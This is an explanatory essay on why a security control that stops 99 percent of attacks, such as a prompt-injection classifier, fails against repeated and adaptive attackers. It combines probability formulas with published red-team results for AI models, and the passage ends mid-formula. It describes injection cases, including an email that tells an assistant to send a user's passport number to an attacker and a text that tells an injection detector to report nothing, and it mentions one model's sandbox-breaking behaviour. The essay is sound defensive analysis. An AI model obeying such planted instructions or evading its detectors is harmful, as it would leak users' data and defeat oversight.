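# Why a security control that works 99 percent of the time is not enough, and how to design for its failure

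## The argument and the terms it uses

A security control is a measure that stops people from damaging or misusing a system, such as a password check, a spam filter, or a lock on the server room door. Some controls stop every attack of the kind their designers had in mind, while others, including most of the filters that companies now put around artificial intelligence (AI) systems, stop most attacks but let a few through. A control that stops 99 of every 100 attacks is weak protection if the attacker can try repeatedly. Attackers often lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, and if each attempt had an independent one percent chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred would more likely than not get through. The usual reply is that no security measure is perfect, so 99 percent is as much as anyone can reasonably ask, but whether that is right depends on the kind of control.

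### Probabilistic and deterministic controls

A probabilistic control is a security measure that engineers expect to miss some share of attacks even when it is built and used correctly. The standard example is a classifier, a program trained on labelled texts to tell hostile ones from harmless ones. "Probabilistic" refers here to the share of attacks that get past the control. The program itself need not behave randomly, and many classifiers return the same verdict on the same text every time.

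A deterministic control, when correctly built, blocks every action its rule forbids. An example is a fixed permission check that lets only the accounts department open the payroll file. The control guarantees nothing beyond its rule, so if the rule's author forgot the backup copy of that file, salary data can leak from the copy even when the check works correctly.

Microsoft (2025) uses this pair of terms for its defences against hostile text in AI products. The company marks untrusted passages so that the model can distinguish them from instructions, and it runs a detector over incoming text, but either measure can fail. It also blocks known methods of smuggling data out and describes this blocking as deterministic.

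An attempt is one try by an attacker against one target. The per-attempt failure rate, *p*, is the chance that a single attempt gets past the control, so a control that stops 99 attempts in 100 has a *p* of 0.01. A breach is an attempt that achieves the attacker's goal. Getting past one control is not always enough for a breach, since a message can get through a filter and still fail for another reason.

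### An assistant that reads hostile mail

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. An agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. An email assistant that can open a user's messages and send replies is an agent.

*How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, published by the programmer Willison in January 2025, describes a test that a security team at Google DeepMind built around such an assistant. The user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and later in the same conversation asks for a summary of the latest email. An attacker wrote that email, and it contains instructions to send the private details to an address the attacker controls. If the model follows them, the attacker gets the passport number, even though the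 user only asked for a summary.

The email case is an example of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data that a language model reads are meant to make it act against its user or operator. A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email case. In *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, an article for Microsoft, Ho treats jailbreaks and prompt injections as direct and indirect forms of "prompt attack". Some older writing also uses "prompt injection" for hostile text from the user.

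If a classifier with a *p* of 0.01 screens the emails that reach the assistant, the attacker's first email will probably fail, but the attacker can send another. Willison called such a filter "effectively worthless" because one successful theft is enough. Nobody can take back a passport number after it has been stolen.

### Why 99 percent can be reliable and insecure

In much of engineering, a 99 percent success rate is respectable, and for some purposes it is excellent. If the email assistant misunderstands one request in a hundred, the user notices, rephrases the request and carries on. The failures are random and mostly affect unimportant messages, and the odd phrasing that caused one may not come up again for months.

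Unlike accidents, attackers search for the cases where a control fails, and when they find one they use it again, on the same target and on others. Security researchers use the term "adaptive attacker" for someone who changes the attack in response to the control and to earlier results. The 99 percent figure means much less against such a person, because it is an average over a particular collection of inputs and the attacker does not have to choose from that collection. For example, a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text may fail on only one percent of the collection, but it fails every time on the text the attacker has found. The attacker will also attach that text to the most damaging request available, whereas accidental failures would have fallen mostly on trivial requests.

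A 99 percent success rate, even if accurate, measures only how often the control works on traffic like the test traffic. The operator of an email assistant also needs to know how long a determined attacker would take to find an email that gets past the control.

### Willison's statement and the objection to it

The best-known short form of the argument dates from September 2022, when prompt injection had just been named and developers were proposing to fix it with more AI. One model would screen incoming text for signs of an attack, or check the output for signs that one had succeeded. A simpler variant rearranged the prompt so that the developer's instructions came last. Willison (2022) replied in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that in security "a solution that works 99% of the time is no good", because adversaries will find the remaining one percent. His example was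 a text by Marco Bueno that addressed both the assistant and the injection detector, and told the detector to report nothing. The screening model reads the same hostile text as the model it protects, so it is open to the same kind of manipulation.

Willison also noted that attacks spread quickly. People had just subverted a bot on Twitter, and others soon adapted the attacks they saw, since anyone who could write English could construct one. His article is less harsh than its slogan, because he allowed exceptions. If a user types something malicious and privately receives a strange answer, perhaps nobody is harmed, and for some applications a mitigation that works 95 percent of the time may be good enough. But he also thought there may be systems that nobody should build until a robust solution exists.

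Willison (2025) thinks it is false that no security fix is 100 percent reliable, an objection he heard so often that he answered it in a separate note on 16 June 2025. He wrote that using parameterized queries fully protects his systems against SQL injection. If he makes a mistake in applying them and somebody reports it, he can fix the mistake and be back at 100 percent. If the world's defences against SQL injection were only 99 percent effective, no activity that depends on a relational database would be safe. He concluded that it is reasonable to want a fix that works every time when correctly applied.

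### How far the SQL comparison holds

SQL is the language programs use to give commands to most databases. For example, a website might ask for a customer's name and use it to look up their balance. A carelessly written program builds the SQL command by appending the visitor's text to a fixed beginning. If a visitor enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or alter an entire database through a single input field.

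With a parameterized query, the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the database engine treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up. If the visitor typed an attack, the engine searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds none. This defense doesn't depend on a list of forbidden phrases, and it works however ingenious the attacker is.

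The claim of 100 percent is slightly too strong. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) notes that programmers cannot parameterize every part of an SQL query, such as the name of a table. They need another defence there, for instance accepting only names from a fixed list, which is also a deterministic rule. In 2022 Willison also named escaping, which neutralises special characters in the visitor's text, as a guaranteed fix, though he preferred parameterized queries. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, lists parameterized queries first among the defences and strongly discourages escaping. The 2025 version of the argument, which mentions only parameterized queries, is therefore sounder.

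A more serious difficulty is that programmers sometimes forget to write queries safely. A company with thousands of queries in its code may well have one that was built unsafely, and an attacker who probes every page of the site will find it, just as an attacker finds the gap in a classifier. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring about the better defaults that have since made the attack rare. The objector is therefore right that organisations do not achieve 100 percent.

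Despite this objection, the two defenses still differ in what happens after a failure. The forgotten query is on an identifiable line of code. Once the programmer rewrites that line, the hole is gone for good, and the company can search the rest of its code for the same mistake. When a classifier misses an attack, its developers can add the text to the training data, and the retrained classifier will probably stop that text and close variants, but nobody knows how many other texts still get through. David C makes a related point about filters that block known phrases, which is that there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. Developers can lower a classifier's miss rate, sometimes by a lot, but no known correction would reduce it to zero.

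The reason is that a language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or mark the email as data, but David C describes such methods as adding a distinction on top of a technology that has none built in. Most providers now offer a separate field for instructions, the system prompt, which resembles the placeholder in a parameterized query. Willison added a note to his article in August 2024 saying that the system prompt had not proved fully reliable.

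David C nevertheless calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He has met many security professionals who think prompt injection is a variant of SQL injection and so assume that a similar fix will work. He disagrees with Willison less than this suggests, because Willison uses SQL injection to show what a proper fix looks like, while David C warns that prompt injection "may never" have one. He advises treating the risk as permanent and reducing both its likelihood and its impact.

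### Older roots: work factor and the search for flaws

The idea that a control's strength depends on who is attacking it is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected design principles for secure systems that engineers still teach. One principle, taken from physical security, is the work factor: a designer compares the resources needed to get around a mechanism with those a potential attacker has.

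Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days without sleep to try them all, which is adequate protection for many purposes. A computer that tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second. In both cases the password rejects 99.9998 percent of random guesses, a far better per-attempt rate than 99 percent, but it is useless against the computer because each guess takes so little time and effort.

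Saltzer and Schroeder thought that the work factor principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Many mechanisms have no list of possibilities for an attacker to work through, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation. It is difficult to estimate how long that search will take. Classifiers present the same problem because nobody can list all the inputs on which they fail.

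Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, attempted such an estimate in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of use. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing a year.

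The product has a million bugs, and each appears once per billion hours on average, so a bug appears once every 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds about one bug a year. Brian, with 10,000 times the effort, finds about 10,000, or one percent of the total. Since Paddy's bug could be any of the million, the chance that Brian has already found it is also about one percent.

The paper gives different results, 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which do not follow from its inputs. They would be correct if Brian had 100 million hours a year. Anderson's textbook of the same year repeats the story in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* with the consistent figures of 10,000 and one percent. It uses 100 million hours only in a further case, in which Brian drafts 50,000 computer science graduates. The error does not weaken the argument, because the corrected numbers are worse for the defender.

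For Brian to have a 99 percent chance of knowing the bug that Paddy finds, he must have found 99 percent of all the bugs. *System Evaluation and Assurance* gives the probability that a single bug remains undetected after *t* hours as e^(−*Et*), where *E* is one in a billion here. If this holds for each bug, Brian needs about 4.6 billion hours, or 460 years at his present rate, while Paddy needs one year to find a bug. Even with the drafted graduates working a billion hours over ten years, Brian would have only a 63 percent chance of having found Paddy's first bug (Anderson says that he will find it), and by then Paddy would have found nine more.

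A rate of one failure in 1,000 hours also shows the difference between reliability and security. An ordinary user who spends 40 hours a week on the product would meet a bug about once every six months and might consider the product fairly solid. Paddy would need the same 1,000 hours to find a way in.

Anderson considers some ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only one bug in a hundred affects security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers, which slows him down but doesn't stop him. A single fix may remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might for one common type of memory error and as parameterized queries did for SQL injection. Or the designers can make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs. The attacker's advantage depends on there being many separate flaws. The inputs that a classifier misses meet this condition only in part, because there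 are a great many of them but they come in families, and one round of retraining may remove a family. How far Anderson's odds apply to classifiers is therefore an empirical question.

People often shorten this reasoning to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that the saying makes anything short of perfection look worthless, when defenders win if an attack costs more than the asset is worth to the attacker. This is close to the work factor principle of 1975, with the addition that defenders can raise the attacker's costs by watching for attacks. Anderson's example does not include that added cost, since his attacker, Paddy, tests for 1,000 hours a year and nobody notices him.

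## From a failure rate per attempt to the chance of a breach

The failure rate *p* describes a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. An engineer therefore needs to know success within *k* attempts, the share of targets that the attacker breaches at least once in the first *k* attempts. The share that remains unbreached is the control's attack resistance. A one-line formula calculates success within *k* attempts from *p*, but it assumes that the attempts are independent. In most published tests of AI systems, success is lower than the formula predicts, and in some it is far lower.

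### Repeated attempts against one target

Suppose that a control has a *p* of 0.01 and that every attempt that gets past it is a breach. The control stops one attempt with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, it stops two in a row with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and a hundred in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. In all other cases at least one attempt succeeds, so the attacker's chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.366, or about 63 percent. For any *p* and *k* the chance is

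1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Multiplying 1 percent by 100 attempts gives the average number of successful attempts, which is 1. That average does not make a breach certain, because some attackers will succeed two or three times in their 100 attempts and 37 percent will not succeed at all.

Solving the formula for *k* gives the number of attempts an attacker needs for a chance *q* of at least one success: *k* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. If *p* is 1 percent, the attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50 percent chance and 299 for a 95 percent chance.

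| *p* | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts | Attempts for a 50 percent chance | Attempts for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | over 99.9 percent | 7 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 63 percent | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 1.0 percent | 6,932 | 29,956 |

When *p* is small, the last two columns are close to 0.7/*p* and 3/*p*. Making the control ten times better therefore means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of a breach. This protects well against someone who can manage only 50 attempts, but very little against a program that can send 30,000 messages unnoticed.

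The assumption that attempts are independent is hard to meet. If a classifier always returns the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked email. The attempts have to differ, and even then they may fail for the same reason.

### Sending the same request again

Unlike such a classifier, a language model normally chooses each token with some randomness, so it can refuse a request one time and answer the same request the next. Resending an unchanged request in a fresh conversation is about as close as an attacker can get to independent attempts with a fixed *p*.

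In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, old model from Meta, answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no rewording and no jailbreak. Another language model judged the answers by whether they refused, how specific they were and how convincing they were. This judge had found no successes in the main experiment, which used one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success on half of the requests.

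Those two results are compatible. If all 50 requests had the same *p*, a rate of 0.7 percent would breach half of them within 100 attempts each. At that rate, a test that tries each request once would show no failures about 71 percent of the time. A clean result from a one-attempt test is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when an attacker keeps trying.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues also used a cruder judge that counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, and it reported successes on all 50 requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. With 100 answers per request, it will report at least one false success on 63 percent of the requests even if the model never fails.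 A tester who raises *k* therefore needs a more accurate judge.

Differences in *k* can also distort comparisons between attacks. On a model called Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that repeatedly reworded requests with one that wrapped them in a science-fiction story. The rewording method came out 32 percentage points ahead when it generated up to 25 answers per request and the story method generated one. When the researchers allowed each method at most five answers, the rewording method trailed by 50 points. They had also cut the number of separate searches the rewording method ran, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.

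### One message to many targets

An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims without having to know who they are. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the model's testing, Anthropic warns that one hostile text on a public webpage can compromise any agent that processes the page.

If a million agents read the text and each has a 1 percent chance of obeying it, the expected number of breaches is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. Reducing *p* to 0.01 percent would still leave an expected 100 breaches. With the 1 percent failure rate, each user's assistant has a 99 percent chance of resisting the message, but an attacker who does not care which users fall victim is practically certain to succeed against some of them.

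The expected number of breaches is 10,000 whether or not the million outcomes are independent, but independence affects how far the actual count is likely to be from that number. If the outcomes are independent, the count will nearly always be within a few hundred of 10,000. But a million copies of one assistant run the same model behind the same filter. In the extreme case they all respond alike, so there is a 1 percent chance of a million breaches and a 99 percent chance of none. Real deployments probably fall between these two cases, because the copies share weaknesses but work on different tasks. An operator who plans for 10,000 breaches could therefore face far more.

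### Two meanings of "fails 1 percent of the time"

Testers usually attack an AI system in a number of scenarios, each with its own task, data and goal for the attacker. In one, for example, the attacker might try to steal a passport number through an email summary. Two very different controls could both fail 1 percent of the time across scenarios.

The control may fail on 1 percent of attempts in every scenario. Repeated attempts then raise the chance of a breach in all of them. By the formula, after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has breached about 63 percent of the scenarios.

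The control may instead fail on every attempt in 1 percent of scenarios and never fail in the rest. Repeated attempts then don't help the attacker, who breaches 1 percent of scenarios on the first try and no more after the hundredth. A test that makes one attempt per scenario cannot distinguish this control from one that fails on 1 percent of attempts in every scenario, because both show a 1 percent failure rate.

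If a control always fails in 1 percent of scenarios and works in the rest, an attacker with a single fixed target will probably fail. But an attacker who can choose among scenarios will search for the weak ones, and the formula then applies to the number of scenarios tried. Someone who tries 100 different scenarios at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one where the control fails, and every later attempt in that scenario will succeed. Someone attacking an email assistant might vary the task, the file format or the language until an attack works.

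Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 include a similar case. An automated attacker called Shade, supplied by the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason in writing before acting, and no additional safeguards, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had failed at the average rate, about nine of the 14 would have been breached by the formula's estimate.

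In the weak scenario, the failure rate was 7.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who knew about the scenario would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. The other 13 scenarios withstood 200 attempts each, but their true failure rates may not be zero. A scenario with a 1 percent failure rate would withstand 200 attempts about one time in eight.

The browser test in the same system card shows that the two readings can rank models differently. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to test systems by attacking them, wrote the attacks, and each of 129 scenarios received 10 attempts. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 0.93 percent of attempts, or 12 failures across nine scenarios. At least six of those nine scenarios failed only once in ten attempts, so they are better described as occasional failures than as consistent weaknesses. Opus 5 failed on 3.7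 percent of attempts, four times as many, but its failures were concentrated in 11 scenarios, each of which failed more than four times in ten on average.

A buyer would see a large difference between the two models when comparing them by attempts, but hardly any when comparing them by scenarios. These figures are for the models without safeguards. Anthropic states that its browser product always runs with safeguards, and with the strongest set switched on, no attack on either model succeeded.

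### Why varying rates pull the average below the formula

Most controls lie between the two extremes and fail more often in some scenarios than in others. When the failure rate varies this way, the attacker's chance of success within *k* attempts, averaged over the scenarios, is lower than the formula gives for the average rate. Suppose a control never fails in half of the scenarios and fails 2 percent of the time in the other half, for an average rate of 1 percent. After 100 independent attempts in each scenario, the attacker has breached 87 percent of the weak half and none of the strong half, or 43 percent overall, compared with 63 percent from the formula.

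This happens because an attacker needs only one success per scenario. In weak scenarios, that success comes early and later ones add nothing, while attempts in strong scenarios still fail. Mathematically, the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* grows, so averaging the chance of a breach across scenarios gives a lower result than applying the formula to the average *p* (a case of Jensen's inequality). The two results are equal for every spread of *p* only when *k* = 1.

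A more uneven spread has a larger effect. Statisticians often describe a rate that varies between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a mean of 0.1/10, or 1 percent. In about half of its scenarios, the control fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, and in about 6 percent it fails more than once in 20. The share of scenarios in which the control resists all *k* attempts is the product of the fractions (*b* + *i*)/(*a* + *b* + *i*), with *i* running from 0 to *k* − 1.

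For *k* = 100 this product is about 0.78, so the attacker breaches about 22 percent of the scenarios. After 1,000 attempts per scenario, the share is still only 37 percent. To breach half of them, the attacker needs roughly 9,700 attempts per scenario, compared with 69 under the simple formula. Each failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is one of the strong ones. Among scenarios that have resisted 100 attempts, the next attempt has an average chance of success of 0.1/110, or about 0.09 percent.

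The parameters are invented, and the 22 percent result is an average over scenarios, so it helps the operator of a particular system only if that system is typical. In a scenario where *p* is 5 percent, a breach within 100 attempts is almost certain, however low the average. The 22 percent figure is therefore misleading for an operator whose system may be among the weak 6 percent.

### Anthropic's published curves

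Few developers have published success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI had not published them for GPT-5.2, nor had Google for Gemini 3. Anthropic has published them in several system cards, and its figures allow a rough test of the formula.

The attacks differ between these tests, and so does the meaning of an "attempt". For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Gray Swan took attacks from a public arena where thousands of expert red-teamers compete to break AI models. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan picked the attacks that had worked against more than one model. An attempt in this test was one hostile text that somebody had already written and tested on other models.

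The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for prompt injections against the model as 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after 10 and 63 percent after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent after 10 and 99 percent after 100, so the formula is nearly right for 10 attempts and much too high for 100. It is also too high for two competitors from that period in the same chart, which Willison reproduced on his weblog. After 1, 10 and 100 attempts, the rates were 12.5, 60.7 and 92.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 12.6, 58.2 and 87.8 percent for GPT-5.1. For both, the formula gives about 74 percent after 10 attempts and almost 100 percent after 100.

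The 63 percent figure is likely to overstate the success rate of prompt injection alone. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) puts Opus 4.5 at 16.5 percent after 100 attempts. This newer figure covers only instructions hidden in outside data, and it came after Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected errors in the grading. The combined chart in the Opus 4.5 card also included jailbreaks and other attacks by the user, and Anthropic reported that adding them raised success rates across the board. The wider range of attacks probably explains much of the gap, though the grading corrections may account for some of it.

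The computer-use test in the Opus 4.6 card was harsher. Shade attacked scenarios in which the model always had the chance to come across the hostile text, and it had 200 attempts to refine its attack in each. With extended thinking and no additional safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 200 attempts breached 78.6 percent of the scenarios. If attempts were independent, a 17.8 percent success rate would give a 98 percent chance of a breach after 20 attempts and near certainty after 200. If the test used the same 14 scenarios as the later one, 78.6 percent is 11 of them, and no attack succeeded in the other three. Anthropic thinks success rates in real use would probably be lower, because real tasks are more complex and real attackers have fewer advantages.

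Safeguards in that test nearly halved the single-attempt success rate, from 17.8 to 9.7 percent, but success within 200 attempts fell only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. When *k* is large, halving *p* mostly delays breaches in the weak scenarios a little.

Gray Swan tested Opus 5 (July 2026) with a new set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, building on an earlier public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. All the attacks were instructions hidden in outside data, and they had already worked on several other models. An attempt again meant one ready-made attack. Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.2 percent after one attempt and 2.0 percent after 15. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 15 would be about 3 percent. The 0.2 percent is rounded, but even an exact figure of 0.15 percent would give 2.2 percent, which is still above the reported 2.0.

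| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, arena attacks (November 2025) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, arena attacks (November 2025) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use (February 2026) | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, hidden instructions (July 2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding (July 2026) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
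| Opus 5, computer use (July 2026) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser (July 2026) | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Sonnet 5, browser (July 2026) | 0.93% | 10 | 9% | 7.0% |

All the rows are for models without additional safeguards, except possibly those from the Opus 4.5 chart, for which Anthropic does not specify this. Every reported value is below the formula's prediction, as expected if scenarios differ in strength. The formula is most accurate when *k* times *p* is small, because few scenarios then fail twice.

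Besides varying strength, repeated use of the same attack may be part of the explanation. In the Shade tests of Opus 5, the single-attempt rate is an average over all 200 attempts. An automated attacker that finds a working text can keep using it in the same scenario, and each repeated success raises the average without breaching another scenario. The 15 successes in the one weak computer-use scenario could come from 15 different texts or from one text used 15 times. A test that stopped at the first success and recorded the number of attempts would settle this.

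A headline figure can also look better than it is when it counts individual attempts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, with improved safeguards, 1.4 percent of the individual attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered in the browser succeeded. This figure is a value of *p*. The attacker made up to 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments that the attacker eventually breached may have been much higher.

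The Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 figures are now out of date, and Anthropic has released newer models than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, followed in October. It largely matched the stronger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test. Most of its remaining weakness on that test was in graphical computer use, so results still vary between scenarios in the newer models. The latest release is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security covered in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting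 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### When the attacker learns between attempts

An engineer might conclude from these curves that the formula is a safe upper limit, but it is not. Varying scenarios pull the result down, while an attacker who learns from each failure pushes it up, because the later attempts have a better chance than the first. If the chance of success is *p*₁ on the first attempt, *p*₂ on the second if the first has failed, and so on, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

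1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

Suppose that an attacker's first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and that the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the chance by one percentage point on the next attempt. The chance of a breach is then 43 percent after 10 attempts and 90 percent after 20. The formula with a constant 1 percent gives under 10 percent and 18 percent. A tester who measured only first attempts would have correctly reported a *p* of 1 percent but badly underestimated the danger.

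Measuring how fast real attackers learn requires experiments with adaptive attacks. As an indication of the scale, VentureBeat cites a finding by Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent in conversations of several turns. At the baseline rate, it would take 35 independent attempts to have the same 78.5 percent chance of at least one success.

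Attackers also improve from one test to the next. In the computer-use test of November 2025, Shade made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and never succeeded, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks, and three months later a stronger version of Shade breached 78.6 percent of the scenarios against the same model within 200 attempts. With the November rate of zero, the formula would have given a zero chance of a breach for every value of *k*.

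## Counting and limiting the attempts

The protection a control gives depends as much on *k*, the number of attempts an attacker gets, as on *p*, and operators can often change *k* more easily. A bank cannot make a four-digit PIN harder to guess, but it can limit the number of guesses by having the cash machine keep the card after three wrong PINs. Engineers have relied on chance in this way for decades, and it works when they can count the possible guesses and know how many the attacker can make.

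### PINs and keys

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who gets three random guesses has a 0.03 percent chance of success. The real chance is somewhat higher because many people choose birthdays and simple patterns, which a thief can try first. Nearly all of the protection comes from the limit on guesses, since without it the thief could try every value until one worked.

A randomly chosen 128-bit encryption key needs no limit on guesses. It has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find the right one, nearly 400 million times the age of the universe.

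*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a login standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires secret keys to have a strength of at least 112 bits. For one-time codes shorter than 64 bits, the login system must limit failed attempts. For longer codes, NIST only recommends a limit. An authenticator is whatever the user logs in with, such as a password or an app that generates codes. The general maximum is 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator on one account, after which the system must disable that authenticator. Against a six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 0.01 percent chance of success.

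For a PIN that unlocks a key stored on a device, the maximum is 10 failed attempts. A thief with the device would have a 0.1 percent chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, the shortest that NIST permits, and a 0.001 percent chance of guessing one with the recommended six digits.

The general limit counts only consecutive failures, and NIST recommends that a successful login by the real user reset the count. An attacker who makes 99 guesses a day against someone who logs in daily therefore never reaches the limit, and makes about 36,000 guesses in a year. Against six-digit codes, that many guesses have a 3.5 percent chance of success, about 350 times the chance with 100 guesses. An operator who wants a firm limit also has to count failures over a longer period.

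Fingerprints and faces have no fixed number of possible values, so testers have to measure *p*. NIST requires that a system wrongly accept at most 1 in 10,000 impostors and allows at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system can detect fakes. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is about 0.5 percent. But the 1 in 10,000 limit applies to impostors who present their own finger. For attackers who present a fake, NIST recommends an acceptance rate below 7 percent. At 7 percent, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is about half. NIST accepts biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so the attacker would also have to steal the device.

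### Address randomization and memory tags

Some programming errors let an attacker send an overlong input that overwrites part of a program's memory, including the address of the code that the program will run next. The attacker can then make the program jump to a function of their choice, but must know where that function is. Address-space randomization loads the code at a random location, so the attacker has to guess.

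Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this defence on a web server running 32-bit Linux, to which they added a flaw modelled on a real one. The code's location had 16 random bits, or 65,536 possibilities, so the defence stopped 99.998 percent of single guesses. Each wrong guess crashed one worker process, but the server started a replacement with the same layout, and the attacker could guess again. The attacker could make about 150 guesses a second and needed about 32,768 on average. In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810.

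Shacham and colleagues showed that choosing a new random location after every failed guess only doubles the attacker's expected work. When the location stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong value and finds the right one after about 2¹⁵ = 32,768 guesses on average. When the location changes every time, the attacker cannot rule anything out, but each guess still has a 1 in 65,536 chance, so the expected number of guesses is 2¹⁶ = 65,536. At the same speed, the attack would take seven minutes instead of three and a half.

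Re-randomizing helps little because it only erases what the attacker has learned from failed guesses, which is very little in a search like this one. Adding random bits is far more effective because each bit doubles the attacker's work. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits. At 150 guesses a second, searching 40 bits would take more than a century on average.

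They also thought a program that watches for crashes would help little. A human administrator cannot diagnose the problem in 216 seconds. If the program shuts the server down automatically, anyone who can cause a crash can take the site offline. If it reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still find the location in about two and a half days on average. Blocking the source of the bad requests fails against someone who controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers, because no computer has to connect twice.

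Memory tags leave the attacker even fewer possibilities. The processor attaches a small number called a tag to each block of memory and to each pointer that may refer to it, and stops the program if the two tags differ. A 4-bit tag has 16 values, so a random guess matches 1 time in 16, and an attacker who can keep guessing independently has about an even chance of a match within 11 guesses. Tags can still be worthwhile if the first mismatch ends the attack, because the attacker then fails 15 times out of 16. They are also good at exposing accidental errors, because nobody is trying to make the tags match.

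All of these calculations assume that the attacker has to guess. Shacham and colleagues mention a different kind of flaw that can make a program reveal one of its own addresses. An attacker who reads that address doesn't need to guess, however many random bits it has.

### Random markers around untrusted text

Some developers have applied the same idea to prompt injection. An application can place markers before and after an email and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. If the markers are always the same, an attacker can write the closing marker into the email and put hostile instructions after it, so they appear to come from the developer.

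Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed choosing the markers at random for each request from a list of *n* pairs. An attacker who knows the list guesses the right pair with probability 1/*n*. The model may also obey the hostile text after a wrong guess, with a probability *m* that depends on the model and the marker. The chance of success is then
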